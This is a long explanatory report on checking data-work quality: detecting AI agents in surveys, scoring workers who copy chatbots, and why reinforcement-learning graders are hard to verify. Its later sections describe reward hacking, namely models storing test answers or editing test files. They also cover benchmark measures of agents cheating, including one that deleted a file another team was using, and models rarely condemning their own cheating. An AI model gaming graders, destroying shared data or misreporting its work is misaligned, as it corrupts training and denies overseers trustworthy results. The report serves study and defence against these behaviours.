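*Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) is Prolific's report on a test of its own detector, which looks for non-human behaviour throughout a survey. The company gave a survey to 125 people and to five AI agents, which each took it 25 times. The detector classified all 250 submissions correctly. Ordinary attention checks caught 32% of the agent submissions, and 14% of the people failed them. Visual puzzles caught every agent submission, but 29% of the people failed them too. Prolific had chosen participants with the highest approval ratings, who may be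 easier to recognise as human than the average worker. Outside researchers cannot test the detector.

Zhang and colleagues ran a more independent test. They tried 12 methods and kept the five that caught many commercial agents but hardly any of the 211 people who took the survey in person. Together, the five methods flagged 2.4% of those people, every run by commercial agents with simple instructions, and every run by agents working alone with an enhanced version of Westwood's instructions. When the researchers then used the five methods on seven survey platforms, they flagged 6.0% of respondents on Prolific, 10.8% on CloudResearch's Connect, 41.0% on Mechanical Turk, and between 8.6% and 19.6% on the other four.

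One agent passed the tests every time, but its designer knew exactly what they were and could practise on the survey. Each run cost $6.23 and the survey paid $1, so cheating would have lost money, at least at current prices. The result also gives requesters a good reason to change their tests and keep the details private.

These rates are much higher than those in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, the Prolific-funded study that flagged 1% or less everywhere except Mechanical Turk. Zhang and colleagues' tests can also flag people who paste text or look up answers, which may explain much of the gap. The tests could also miss someone who gets a chatbot's help with only a few answers, which is the more common problem in paid writing.

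### Supervised work

A requester can also watch people work, in person or on a video call, for signs that they are consulting a chatbot. Glancing away is one such sign, but an honest worker may do the same to think or to read their own notes. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) say in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* that live sessions with spoken answers offer the highest level of verification but need far more staff. Requiring spoken answers also excludes people who write well but speak the language poorly.

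There is little direct evidence on how much supervision reduces AI use. Zhang and colleagues assumed the people they supervised were honest, so their study cannot be used to measure the effect. In Xu and Malkin's pilot, 88 students took a survey in person, and the researchers saw none of the browsing on other websites that was common among online participants. This suggests that people behave differently when someone is in the room.

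Supervision is easier to afford when the work pays more per hour. A supervisor who earns $30 an hour and watches one person at a time would add $2.50 to a five-minute survey that pays $1.25, which triples its price. The same supervisor would add $90, or 20%, to a $450 rubric that takes a specialist three hours. A vendor could reduce these costs by having each supervisor watch several people at once or by supervising only a sample of the work. But many professionals do this work from home at odd hours, and some would leave if they had to book supervised sessions.

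### How many accusations are false

The share of flagged workers who are innocent depends on how many workers use AI, and it can be much higher than the detector's false positive rate. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the people who use AI and wrongly flags 5% of those who don't. If 100 of 1,000 workers use AI, it flags 90 of them and 45 of the 900 honest workers, so a third of the 135 flagged workers are innocent. If only 20 of the 1,000 use AI, it flags 18 of them and 49 of the 980 honest workers, so 73% of the flagged workers are innocent.

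| Share of workers who use AI | AI users caught, per 1,000 workers | Honest workers flagged | False accusations | False accusations if only 0.6% of honest workers are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 25 | 5% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 90 | 45 | 33% | 6% |
| 2% | 18 | 49 | 73% | 25% |

A platform that successfully discourages AI use therefore makes its detector's accusations less trustworthy, even though the detector has not changed.

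The last column uses the false positive rate that Prolific reports for its check on AI-written text. Prolific also says that 98.7% of the check's flags are correct. If both figures come from the same test, at least 31% of the answers in that test must have been AI-written. On a real job where 2% of workers use AI, only about 75% of the flags would be correct, assuming the check catches 90% of those workers.

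Prolific's separate check for agents has flagged 0.04% of more than a million submissions, so its false positive rate on those submissions can't be above 0.04%. This is much stronger evidence of a low false positive rate than a test on 125 people. But the check still flagged at least 400 submissions, and the 0.04% figure doesn't show how many of them came from agents.

A similar calculation with Zhang and colleagues' data suggests that a flag from their tests is good evidence of cheating on Mechanical Turk but weak evidence on Prolific. If the tests catch every cheat and wrongly flag the same 2.4% of honest people online as they did in person, then about 39% of the people they flagged on Prolific were innocent, compared with about 4% on Mechanical Turk. The 2.4% comes from only five wrongly flagged people, so the true rate could plausibly be above 5%, in which case most of the flags on Prolific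 would be false.

### Dismissing workers

A requester running a survey can exclude responses on weak evidence with little harm to participants if it still pays them. Leaving out 67 doubtful responses and paying $1.25 for each would cost $84, and nobody would lose a job. Xu and Malkin paid everyone, whatever their logs showed. The main risk is to the data, because a detector that flags formal writing could disproportionately remove educated or careful participants.

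Dismissing a contractor requires much better evidence, partly because vendors check the same people repeatedly. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of honest submissions and its errors are independent, someone who submits 20 pieces of honest work has a 64% chance of at least one flag. At Prolific's 0.6% rate, the chance is still 11%. Dismissing people after one flag would therefore remove many honest workers, especially the most productive ones. Counting flags helps if the errors are random, but not if a person's normal style triggers the detector, because that person will be flagged repeatedly.

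Human review only partly solves the problem of false accusations. Prolific advises researchers to confirm its most serious flags with a brief manual review before rejecting the work. Suppose a reviewer judges 76% of both human and AI texts correctly, and the reviewer's mistakes are independent of those made by the detector with the 5% false positive rate. When 10% of workers use AI, the review reduces the share of accusations that are false from 33% to 14%. When 2% use AI, 46% of accusations are still false after the review. The review also clears about a quarter of the flagged workers who did use AI. It may help less in practice, because a reviewer who knows that software has flagged an answer may be too ready to agree, and text that a classifier labels as AI will often sound like AI to a person too.

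Less certain results need more care. Prolific says a mixed result from its check for AI agents can have an innocent explanation, such as the use of accessibility tools. It tells workers that a flag is "a signal for the researcher to review, not a decision", and that if a researcher rejects their work, they should contact the researcher and explain. But the platform can temporarily bar people from taking studies, and its support team can't lift or shorten the restriction, so an honest person could lose several days' work.

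The rules on OpenAI's projects bar reviewers from saying why they suspect AI use. This protects the detection methods but makes it hard for honest workers to defend themselves. A vendor could keep its methods secret and still let an accused worker show earlier drafts, explain how they reached their answer, or do a similar piece of paid work under supervision. This would cost more than automatic dismissal, but would be worth it when a third of the accused are innocent and each of them is a specialist the vendor has to replace.

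A vendor has even less evidence of AI use when a worker only picks the better of two chatbot answers, because there is no writing to judge and hardly any typing to log.

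## Scoring workers when nobody knows the right answer

When a worker only picks the better of two chatbot answers, a requester can still compare those choices with other workers' choices. Gold questions work for pairs that nearly everyone would judge the same way, but close pairs have no answer key. Peer prediction doesn't need one, because it scores workers by how their answers relate to other workers' answers. A requester can use the scores to set bonuses or decide whose work to trust.

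### Why paying for agreement fails

The simplest scheme is to pay a bonus whenever two workers give the same answer. Suppose workers judge whether a chatbot followed the user's instructions, and the right answer is "yes" half the time. Two careful workers who are each right 80% of the time will agree on 68% of the items (0.8 × 0.8 when both are right, plus 0.2 × 0.2 when both are wrong). If they both always say "yes", they agree on every item without reading any.

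When one label is much more common, a lazy worker can score well on agreement even if nobody else is lazy. If 95% of messages in a job are harmless, careful workers who are right 80% of the time will label 77% of all the messages harmless. Someone who always clicks "harmless" therefore agrees with a careful worker 77% of the time, while two careful workers agree with each other only 68% of the time.

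### Subtracting the agreement that takes no effort

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, proposed a correction. Their rule gives a worker one point for matching a second worker on the same item. It then subtracts how often the two would match if each were answering a different item, which it estimates from their other labels:

score = agreement on the same item − agreement across different items

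With balanced yes-or-no labels, the average scores are as follows.

| What all the workers do | Agreement on the same item | Agreement across different items | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work carefully and are right 80% of the time | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Always say "yes" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Submit one model's answers | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The rule also works against a lone saboteur. The contractor who deliberately chose the worst chatbot answers would score −0.18 among careful workers.

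Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that a worker does best by working carefully and reporting honestly if everyone else does the same and the bonus is large enough. They also proved that no other stable pattern of behaviour earns workers a higher score. Their proof assumes that there are two possible labels, workers who make no effort can only guess, and workers do not know whose answers the requester will compare with theirs.

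The bonus has to pay for the extra time that careful work takes. If that time is worth two cents per label, each point must be worth at least 11 cents, because careful workers earn only 0.18 points more than lazy ones. When 95% of the right labels are the same, a careful worker's average score falls to 0.03, and each point must be worth about 58 cents. Because scores on single items can be negative, Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding one point to every score so that nobody owes money. At 11 cents a point, this would more than double the price of a five-cent label.

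### When workers copy the same model

The last row of the table shows the biggest problem for this rule today. Workers who all copy the same model give identical answers on every item, and those answers vary from item to item as careful answers would. These workers score 0.50, nearly three times the score of honest workers.

Copying a model's answers can raise a worker's score even when nobody else does it. If the model is right 90% of the time and everyone else is honest and right 80% of the time, the copier scores 0.24.

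Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, try to remove this advantage by having the requester label the items with a model too. For yes-or-no labels, their method works like this:

1. The requester sorts the items by the label its own model gave them.
2. It takes an item that a worker labelled and checks whether a second worker gave it the same label.
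3. It picks another item that the second worker labelled and that has the same model label. It checks whether the first worker's original answer matches the second worker's answer there.
4. It subtracts the second result from the first, then averages over many such comparisons.

With more than two labels, the method first learns from the data which pairs of answers count as agreement. A pair counts if, among items with the same model label, workers give those two answers to the same item more often than they would by chance.

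Suppose copiers submit the labels that the requester's model gave. Among the items the model labelled "yes", copiers always say "yes", so they agree 100% of the time both on the same item and across different items, and score 1 − 1 = 0. Suppose also that the model and the honest workers are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors. Honest workers will then say "yes" to 68% of those items. Two honest workers will agree 68% of the time on the same item and 56% of the time across different items, so they score about 0.12.

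Honest workers score lower as the model improves. Their score falls to 0.03 if the model is right 95% of the time, and to zero if it is always right. An honest worker whose answers always match the model's also scores zero, the same as someone who copies the model. The method measures only what workers contribute beyond the model, so it can be unfair to a careful worker who happens to agree with it.

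#### What the method assumes

Real copiers may use a different model from the requester's, or get different answers from the same one. To rule out every kind of cheating, Zhang, Pang and colleagues need the strong assumption that, once the requester knows its own model's label, a copier's label adds almost no information about the right answer or about other copiers' labels.

A weaker assumption is enough if cheats copy or guess on some items and work honestly on the rest. It requires that, after the requester accounts for its own model's labels, honest workers' answers are more closely related to one another than copied answers are to each other or to honest ones. The weaker assumption doesn't cover a worker who judges every item, also asks a model, and says "yes" if either answer is "yes". Such a worker would save no effort, so this kind of cheating is probably rare.

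The researchers tested these assumptions on two sets of human labels. In one, five Mechanical Turk workers judged whether each of 3,459 social media comments was hateful, offensive or toxic. In the other, two ordinary labellers and two experts recruited through Prolific compared pairs of chatbot answers for 10,461 questions. Five language models then labelled the same items.

The strong assumption failed. The weaker one generally held when the requester used the same model as the copiers. The exception was when GPT-4 judged the pairs of chatbot answers, because its separate runs remained more closely related to each other than two people's answers were. If most workers on such a job copied GPT-4, they could still outscore honest workers.

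#### How well it finds copiers

The datasets did not show which workers had cheated, so Zhang, Pang and colleagues replaced some of the workers with simulated cheats. Up to 20% copied a model's answers, up to 20% guessed, and up to 20% gave the most common label nearly every time. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen original worker scores higher than a randomly chosen cheat when the copiers use GPT-4. Random scores would get 0.50.

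| Scoring method | Hateful | Offensive | Toxic | Chatbot preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Agreement minus cross-item agreement | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Taking the model's labels into account | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.85 |

The new method helped most with chatbot preferences. In the worst tenth of the simulations on that data, each of the other three methods scored 0.43 or lower, which means they tended to rank cheats above honest workers. The new method's figure was 0.77.

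The new method scored lower than Dawid–Skene (0.91 against 0.96) when copiers used GPT-3.5 on the preference data. Ordinary methods also do well when there are few copiers or when each uses a different model, because the copiers are then easier to tell apart from the other workers. If the requester doesn't know which model workers are using, it can calculate a score for each likely model and use the lowest. The new method usually needed model labels for only half the items to do better than the version that ignores the model.

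These results justify checking low-scoring workers more closely, but not dismissing them. Even at 0.85, a cheat outscores an honest worker in 15% of comparisons. Some of the original workers may also have been careless or dishonest, which would make the method look worse than it is. The test used old models, and the researchers caution that the method could reward mistakes that people share if models greatly surpass people at a task. The method is therefore better suited to opinions than to questions of fact.

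### Honest minorities and the Bayesian truth serum

Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule has another weakness with opinions, because it assumes that a right answer exists even if nobody knows it. Suppose 80% of people prefer blunt chatbot answers and 20% prefer gentle ones, and every pair they compare contains one of each in random order. An honest person who prefers gentle answers will match only 20% of the others and score −0.30. The same person would score 0.30 by pretending to prefer blunt answers.

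Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, is designed to avoid penalising people for holding unusual opinions. It asks each person for their own answer and for the percentage of people they think will give each answer. An answer earns a high score if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

score = log(actual share ÷ geometric mean of the predicted shares)

Suppose 40% of people prefer gentle answers and predict that 45% will agree with them. The other 60% prefer blunt answers and predict that 25% will choose gentle ones. "Gentle" scores 0.23, because 40% chose it and the geometric mean of the predictions for it was about 32%. "Blunt" scores −0.10, because 60% chose it and the geometric mean was about 66%.

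Workers have a reason to answer honestly because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who prefers blunt answers expects that preference to be more common than the group will predict. In this example the expectation is wrong, but honesty was still that person's best choice given what they believed.

*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) tested the method on 133 people. Participants said whether they recognised each of 72 names and terms, 24 of which were fake. In one group, the third with the highest truth-serum scores got $25 each. In the control group, a random third got the same amount. The truth-serum group claimed to recognise fewer fake items but about as many real ones, even when participants also earned ten cents for every item they said they recognised.

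Participants had heard that the scoring rewarded honesty and that an MIT professor had invented it, which may have influenced their answers. But in another experiment nobody explained the scoring, and people still claimed to recognise fewer fake items as the survey went on.

A simpler incentive, penalizing workers who disagree with other workers, may work as well as the truth serum. Shaw, Horton and Chen compared these and other incentives on Mechanical Turk in *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*. Workers under either one averaged almost half a correct answer more than the control group's 2.08, according to Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011).

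The truth serum is awkward for data work because it needs many people per item and asks each of them an extra question. It can also score people who copy a chatbot above people who answer honestly. If a third of the people copy a chatbot that always prefers gentle answers, and the predictions stay the same, "gentle" scores 0.64 and honest people who prefer blunt answers score −0.50.

### Spot checks against trusted answers

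Workers can also coordinate without a chatbot. If everyone picks the longer of two answers, they will always agree, and their choices will still vary from item to item. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) describes the same problem among students who grade each other's essays and could judge them by length or grammar.

They proved that every scheme that relies only on workers' reports, without prior knowledge of how those reports are related, has this weakness. In some situations, workers will be better off coordinating on something easy to see than doing the job properly.

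They recommend spot checks instead. The requester has a trusted person label a random sample of the items, pays workers for those items according to how well their answers match the trusted labels, and pays a flat rate for the rest. The requester can choose the sample after the work is done, so workers cannot recognise the checks the way they can recognise reused gold questions.

Suppose careful workers match an expert's label 80% of the time, and workers who simply pick the longer answer match it 60% of the time. Being careful takes extra time worth two cents per label, and workers earn $1 for each checked label that matches the expert's. Being careful raises a worker's expected payment by 20 cents per checked label, so it is worth the extra time if the requester checks more than 10% of labels.

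Gao and colleagues show that using peer prediction on the unchecked labels can increase the number of checks needed. If the requester pays for those labels by Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule at $1 a point, workers earn 50 cents per label when they all pick the longer answer, compared with 18 cents when they are all careful. The requester must then check more than 65% of labels for workers to earn more by all being careful than by all picking the longer answer.

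#### The case for peer prediction

Dasgupta and Ghosh had already dismissed random checks as "very wasteful of effort" on the scale needed. The disagreement is partly about which costs to count. Gao and colleagues try to minimise expert checks and assume the rewards cost the requester nothing, as with grades or badges. If an expert paid $30 an hour takes three minutes per check, checking 10% of labels adds an average of 15 cents per label, which is three times the price of a five-cent label. Bonuses add another eight cents.

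The requester could check 1% of labels and pay $10 for a match, which cuts the cost of checking to 1.5 cents per label. But someone who labels 50 items would have only a 40% chance of ever being checked, and might not bother to be careful.

The proof also does not rule out methods that use outside information. In Zhang, Pang and colleagues' method, the requester has its own sample of the model answers that workers might copy, which is information the proof assumes the requester lacks. This helps against copying a model, but not necessarily against other shortcuts, such as picking the longer answer.

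Spot checks also need a reliable answer to check against. When two chatbot answers are close in quality, an expert's choice between them is just another opinion, and paying workers to match it would teach them to imitate the expert. Spot checks can't encourage effort either if a chatbot matches the expert as well as a careful worker does, though Gao and colleagues point out that the buyer would then have no reason to want that effort.

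The practical evidence is limited. *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2020), a later summary by the same three researchers, reports mixed results from experiments on peer prediction. In some, people reported honestly, but in another they colluded on uninformative answers. The researchers say that spot checks worked well over three years in a large university class, but students who care about their grades may behave differently from paid workers.

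### Whether higher pay improves quality

All these schemes pay more for better work. Paying everyone more is easier but may not improve quality. In a 2009 paper, Mason and Watts reported two experiments on Mechanical Turk in which higher pay led people to do more work but not better work. Workers who were paid more thought their work was worth more, so they were no more motivated than the others.

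Raising the pay for every label, regardless of quality, gives workers no added reason to be careful. If careful work takes an extra two cents' worth of time per label, a careless worker saves those two cents whether the label pays five cents or ten. The form of payment did matter in Mason and Watts's study, where paying workers for meeting a quota produced better work for less money than paying them for each piece.

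In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Slivkins and colleagues (2015) tested bonuses for good work in randomised experiments on Mechanical Turk. The bonuses improved quality on some tasks, and on those tasks the exact standard workers had to meet made little difference. This fits Mason and Watts's result, because only people who did well got the bonus. But *Volunteering Versus Work for Pay* compared volunteers with paid workers on a difficult job and found that requesters could use financial incentives to trade quality for speed.

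These experiments are old and mostly concern small online jobs. They do not show that a vendor could replace a $170-an-hour physicist with a cheaper one, since higher pay can attract more capable people even if it doesn't make any one person try harder. Bonuses can also be unfair. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) raises the concern that rewarding effort may disadvantage people with little time or little experience with the task.

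There seems to be no public account of a large vendor using peer prediction to pay its workers, though one may do so privately, since vendors rarely publish their scoring rules. A vendor that used it would have to pay at least two people to judge some of the same items and explain to workers why an honest answer earned them less. It would be easier to leave pay alone and use the scores to decide whose work an expert should check first. An honest worker with a low score would then face an extra review instead of losing money.

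## Why a written grader is harder to check than a label

Bonuses and spot checks can improve labels, but AI developers also buy graders, which have to score answers that nobody has written yet. Developers use graders mainly for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, the grader scores each attempt, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

### Kinds of grader and their mistakes

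Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the expected one. A final-state check examines what the model leaves behind, such as the files in a folder or the entries in a database. A person or a model applies each criterion in a rubric separately, while a model given a judging prompt returns one verdict on the whole output.

Suppose a task asks for a program that prints the median of a list of numbers. The median is the middle number in sorted order, or the average of the two middle numbers if the list has an even length. The grader has three tests. The program must print "2" for the list 3, 1, 2, "5" for a list containing only 5, and "4" for the list 7, 1, 4, 9, 2.

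Another task asks for advice on painkillers. One item in its rubric is "States that a healthy adult should take no more than 4 grams of paracetamol in 24 hours", and a model judges whether each answer meets it.

Both graders can pass a wrong output (a false accept) or fail a right one (a false reject).

| Grader | False accept | False reject |
|---|---|---|
| Three median tests | The program never averages the two middle numbers, so it prints 3 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4 instead of 2.5. All three tests use lists of odd length, so it passes. | A correct program prints "2.0" where the test expects "2". |
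| Paracetamol item | The answer gives the 4-gram limit, then says that twice as much is fine for bad pain. | The answer says "no more than eight 500 mg tablets in 24 hours", and the judge fails to work out that this is 4 grams. |

The faulty median program could be an honest mistake. A model could also pass by storing the three test lists with their answers and never calculating anything. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting a fault in the grader instead of doing the task. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built the programming tasks in *EvilGenie* so that a model can easily store the test answers or edit the test file.

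*Checking the Checkers: A Synthesis of Verifier Noise and Robustness in RLVR* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of grader errors. Simple programs that compare a final answer with a reference mostly err by rejecting right answers in unexpected formats, while AI judges mostly err by accepting wrong ones. On one set of maths problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while an AI judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Both patterns have exceptions, because a grader's errors also depend on who wrote it and exactly what it checks.

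### A grader has to be right about every output

A reviewer can check the label "dark blue" by looking at one photograph, but to check the median tests, the reviewer has to consider every program a model might write, including some no person would think of.

Reading the three tests shows a reviewer only what they check, even though they fit on a single line. People often judge rules without seeing every case, but to notice that a test with an even-length list is missing, the reviewer has to think of the mistake it would catch. Even a perfectly worded judging prompt is not enough, because the verdict also depends on the model that applies it. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments in which AI judges approved an answer that consisted only of a colon.

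Even software that accepts only valid mathematical proofs doesn't check whether the formal statement being proved matches the original problem. If the task's author translated the problem into a formal statement that is easier than intended, a model can earn full marks for proving the easier statement.

### A reviewer sees only a few outputs

Suppose a model solves a hard task in 2% of its attempts and exploits the grader in another 1%. A reviewer who reads 100 random attempts has a 37% chance of seeing no exploits (0.99^100). But the grader rewards only 3% of attempts, so a third of the rewarded attempts are exploits.

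Developers should read only rewarded attempts, because a reviewer who reads ten of them would miss the exploit just 1.7% of the time. This works less well when an exploit is rare at first. If the model exploits the grader in 0.01% of attempts, about 0.5% of rewarded attempts are exploits, and a reviewer who reads 100 of them still has a 61% chance of missing every one. At that rate, a training run of 100,000 attempts would contain about ten exploits. The reviewer also has to recognise an exploit, which is easy with stored answers but hard with a subtle error in a medical answer.

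Software that monitors the training records cannot replace the reviewer. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* for graders that never reject right answers. Such a grader can give the same scores whether every rewarded program is right or some are wrong. Training then produces the same records in both cases, so no method that uses only those records can tell the cases apart. Someone has to add outside information, for example by reading the programs and knowing what a median is. In their experiment with a language model, the grader's score rose while correctness fell. They reversed this by auditing some of the rewarded responses and using the results to correct the training.

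### Training searches for high scores

A labeller who makes a mistake isn't looking for weaknesses in the requester's system, but training does in effect look for weaknesses in a grader. In a common method called GRPO, a model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and each attempt gets an adjustment:

adjustment = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

If one of eight attempts passes, it gets about +2.6 and each failed attempt gets about −0.4. The passing attempt gets the same +2.6 whether the model solved the task or exploited the grader, and training makes that kind of attempt more likely. With the 2% and 1% rates above, about 22% of groups contain a rewarded attempt. In 31% of those groups, every rewarded attempt is an exploit, so training on them reinforces only cheating.

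A model's score can therefore rise while its ability falls. Let p be the share of attempts the grader accepts and q the share of accepted attempts that are exploits. The model's honest success rate is p × (1 − q). If p starts at 3% and q at 1/3, that rate is 2%. If training then raises p to 6% and q to 80%, the score doubles but honest success drops to 1.2%. More generally, Moya and colleagues show that honest success falls whenever p times the rate of increase in q exceeds (1 − q) times the rate of increase in p.

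This has happened in experiments. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a model against a lenient grader while an exact grader also scored every attempt. The lenient score ended at 0.940, but the exact score fell from 0.731 to 0.667 because the model had learned to pad its answers. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment on arithmetic tasks in which Egashira and colleagues deliberately made a grader accept wrong answers containing the word "python". The model trained with that grader solved 0.6% of problems, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a sound grader.

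#### When training does little harm

The best evidence against this worry comes from *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026), which used a real set of 250 programming tasks and a main analysis planned in advance. Zhang trained one copy of a small model on the original tests, about three per task, and another on about 105 automatically generated tests per task.

On tasks where an earlier check had found weak tests, 45.9% of the attempts rewarded under the original tests failed the larger set of tests, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. But this share did not grow during training, and the two copies ended up only 0.2 percentage points apart on new problems. Zhang could rule out a gap of more than about 0.75 points. Two other small models gave broadly similar results.

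Zhang's models seem to have kept making their earlier mistakes rather than learning to exploit the tests. On the task with the most persistent false accepts, all 55 programs confirmed as wrong were different, so there was no single trick to learn. Only about 48% of the false accepts were actually wrong programs, because the larger set of tests also had faults.

So a model doesn't always learn to exploit a faulty grader. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends mostly on whether the model can find an error in the grader and exploit it repeatedly. Zhang's models were tiny by current standards and trained for only 400 steps, so the result is limited reassurance about models that are much better at finding shortcuts.

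### How often current models cheat

Newer models take shortcuts, some far more than others. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages the results over 25 scenarios. The rates for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash below come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report.

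| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan counts more than fooling a grader as cheating. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. A final-state check that measured only free space would have passed the agent.

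The low rates at the top are encouraging, but they come from finished models in scenarios written to measure cheating, so they don't show how often a model would exploit a faulty grader during training. Even a low rate matters when honest success is rare. If a model solves a task honestly in 2% of attempts and exploits the grader in another 0.8%, 29% of its rewarded attempts are exploits.

Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, found a similar proportion in real test results. He gave 22 models 23 hacking puzzles, which a model passes by submitting a hidden piece of text. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the puzzles, but only 26.1% without cheating, so 37.1% of passes involved cheating. The models had web search and, in these runs, no instruction against looking up solutions, so some of the cheating was arguably allowed. When Kouremetis listed the forbidden shortcuts and threatened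 automatic failure, the share of attempts that involved cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%.

The UK's AI Security Institute also found cheating in its hacking tests. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of 475 runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Developers can't rely on asking a model whether it cheated, because the models the institute asked called their own cheating wrong less than half the time.

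### One faulty grader scores many attempts

One wrong label among 10,000 car photographs gives a developer one bad training example, but a faulty grader can reward the same mistake every time the model makes it. Random grading errors do less harm because they don't consistently favour one habit. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Lv and colleagues that reversed the rewards on 40% of maths questions. The model still reached 72.0% on a standard test, compared with 75.9% without the errors.

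In a set of thousands of tasks, a few bad graders may have as little effect as a few bad labels if most tasks are easy, but they can matter much more if most tasks are hard. Suppose a model solves 990 tasks with sound graders in 2% of attempts and exploits ten tasks with faulty graders in half of its attempts. One pass through all 1,000 tasks gives about 20 rewards for correct solutions and five for exploits, so the 1% of tasks with faulty graders produce about a fifth of the rewards.

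The type of exploit also matters, because storing the answers to the median tests helps with only that task, whereas editing the test file could work on every task with the same setup. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that cheating can carry over to new problems. Of the AI agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no earlier submissions. These agents were copying an example, not being trained, so the result is only indirect evidence about the effects of training.

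### A second opinion takes hours

A second label for a car photograph costs about six cents, but a second grader may take as long to write as the first. Writing another three median tests is quick, while another specialist rubric would cost $450, doubling the cost of that part of the task.

A buyer could have someone review the first grader instead, which might take an hour. But the reviewer starts from the author's work and may accept its omissions. Someone who writes a new grader without seeing the first might include an even-length list, and the two graders would give different results for the faulty program. AI models can now write a second grader cheaply, so cost is much less of an objection. As with repeated labels, though, a second grader helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first one's.

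### Whether separate authors make separate mistakes

Engineers once hoped to make software reliable by having separate teams write the same program and taking a majority vote on the results. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. They spent an average of about 48 hours, according to their own logs. Each program had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted program.

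Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected if the failures had been independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). On two of the 1,255 inputs, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, some programs had to check whether three points lay on a straight line from the angle between them. More than one student remembered that the angle could be zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. Forgetting to test the median program on an even-length list is the same kind of mistake.

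Critics blamed the result on inexperienced students, weak testing and a poor development process. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs were at least as reliable as those in the critics' own published experiments. A group led by NASA, using programs from a process much like the one the critics recommended, had also rejected the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson added that people who write test data are likely to make the same mistakes as the programmers. An AI model and whoever writes its tests may likewise overlook the same case, and then a wrong program will pass.

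Separate authors are still useful. In the 1986 experiment, a single program failed on about 700 inputs per million, while a vote of three programs failed on about 40. If the failures had been independent, the vote would have failed on only about one per million. Knight and Leveson did not conclude that voting was useless, and they warned that their result came from one fairly small problem.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million, a smaller improvement than in the original experiment.

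AI judges share mistakes too. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. Nine judges with that correlation are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

Using judges from different companies may not make their errors much more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an error correlation of 0.42 between leading judges from different companies, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's own Gemini judges. The correlation between a leading judge and one with publicly available weights was only 0.07, so a panel that mixes the two kinds may be better, if the weaker judges are accurate enough.

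### What a developer can do with a grader but not a label

One big advantage of graders over labels is that a developer can run them. A developer can run the median tests on 10,000 different programs in minutes, whereas the worker who labelled a photograph can't judge 10,000 slightly altered versions of it with no memory of the earlier ones. Comparing a faulty program with a trusted one on random lists would expose the missing even-length case almost immediately.

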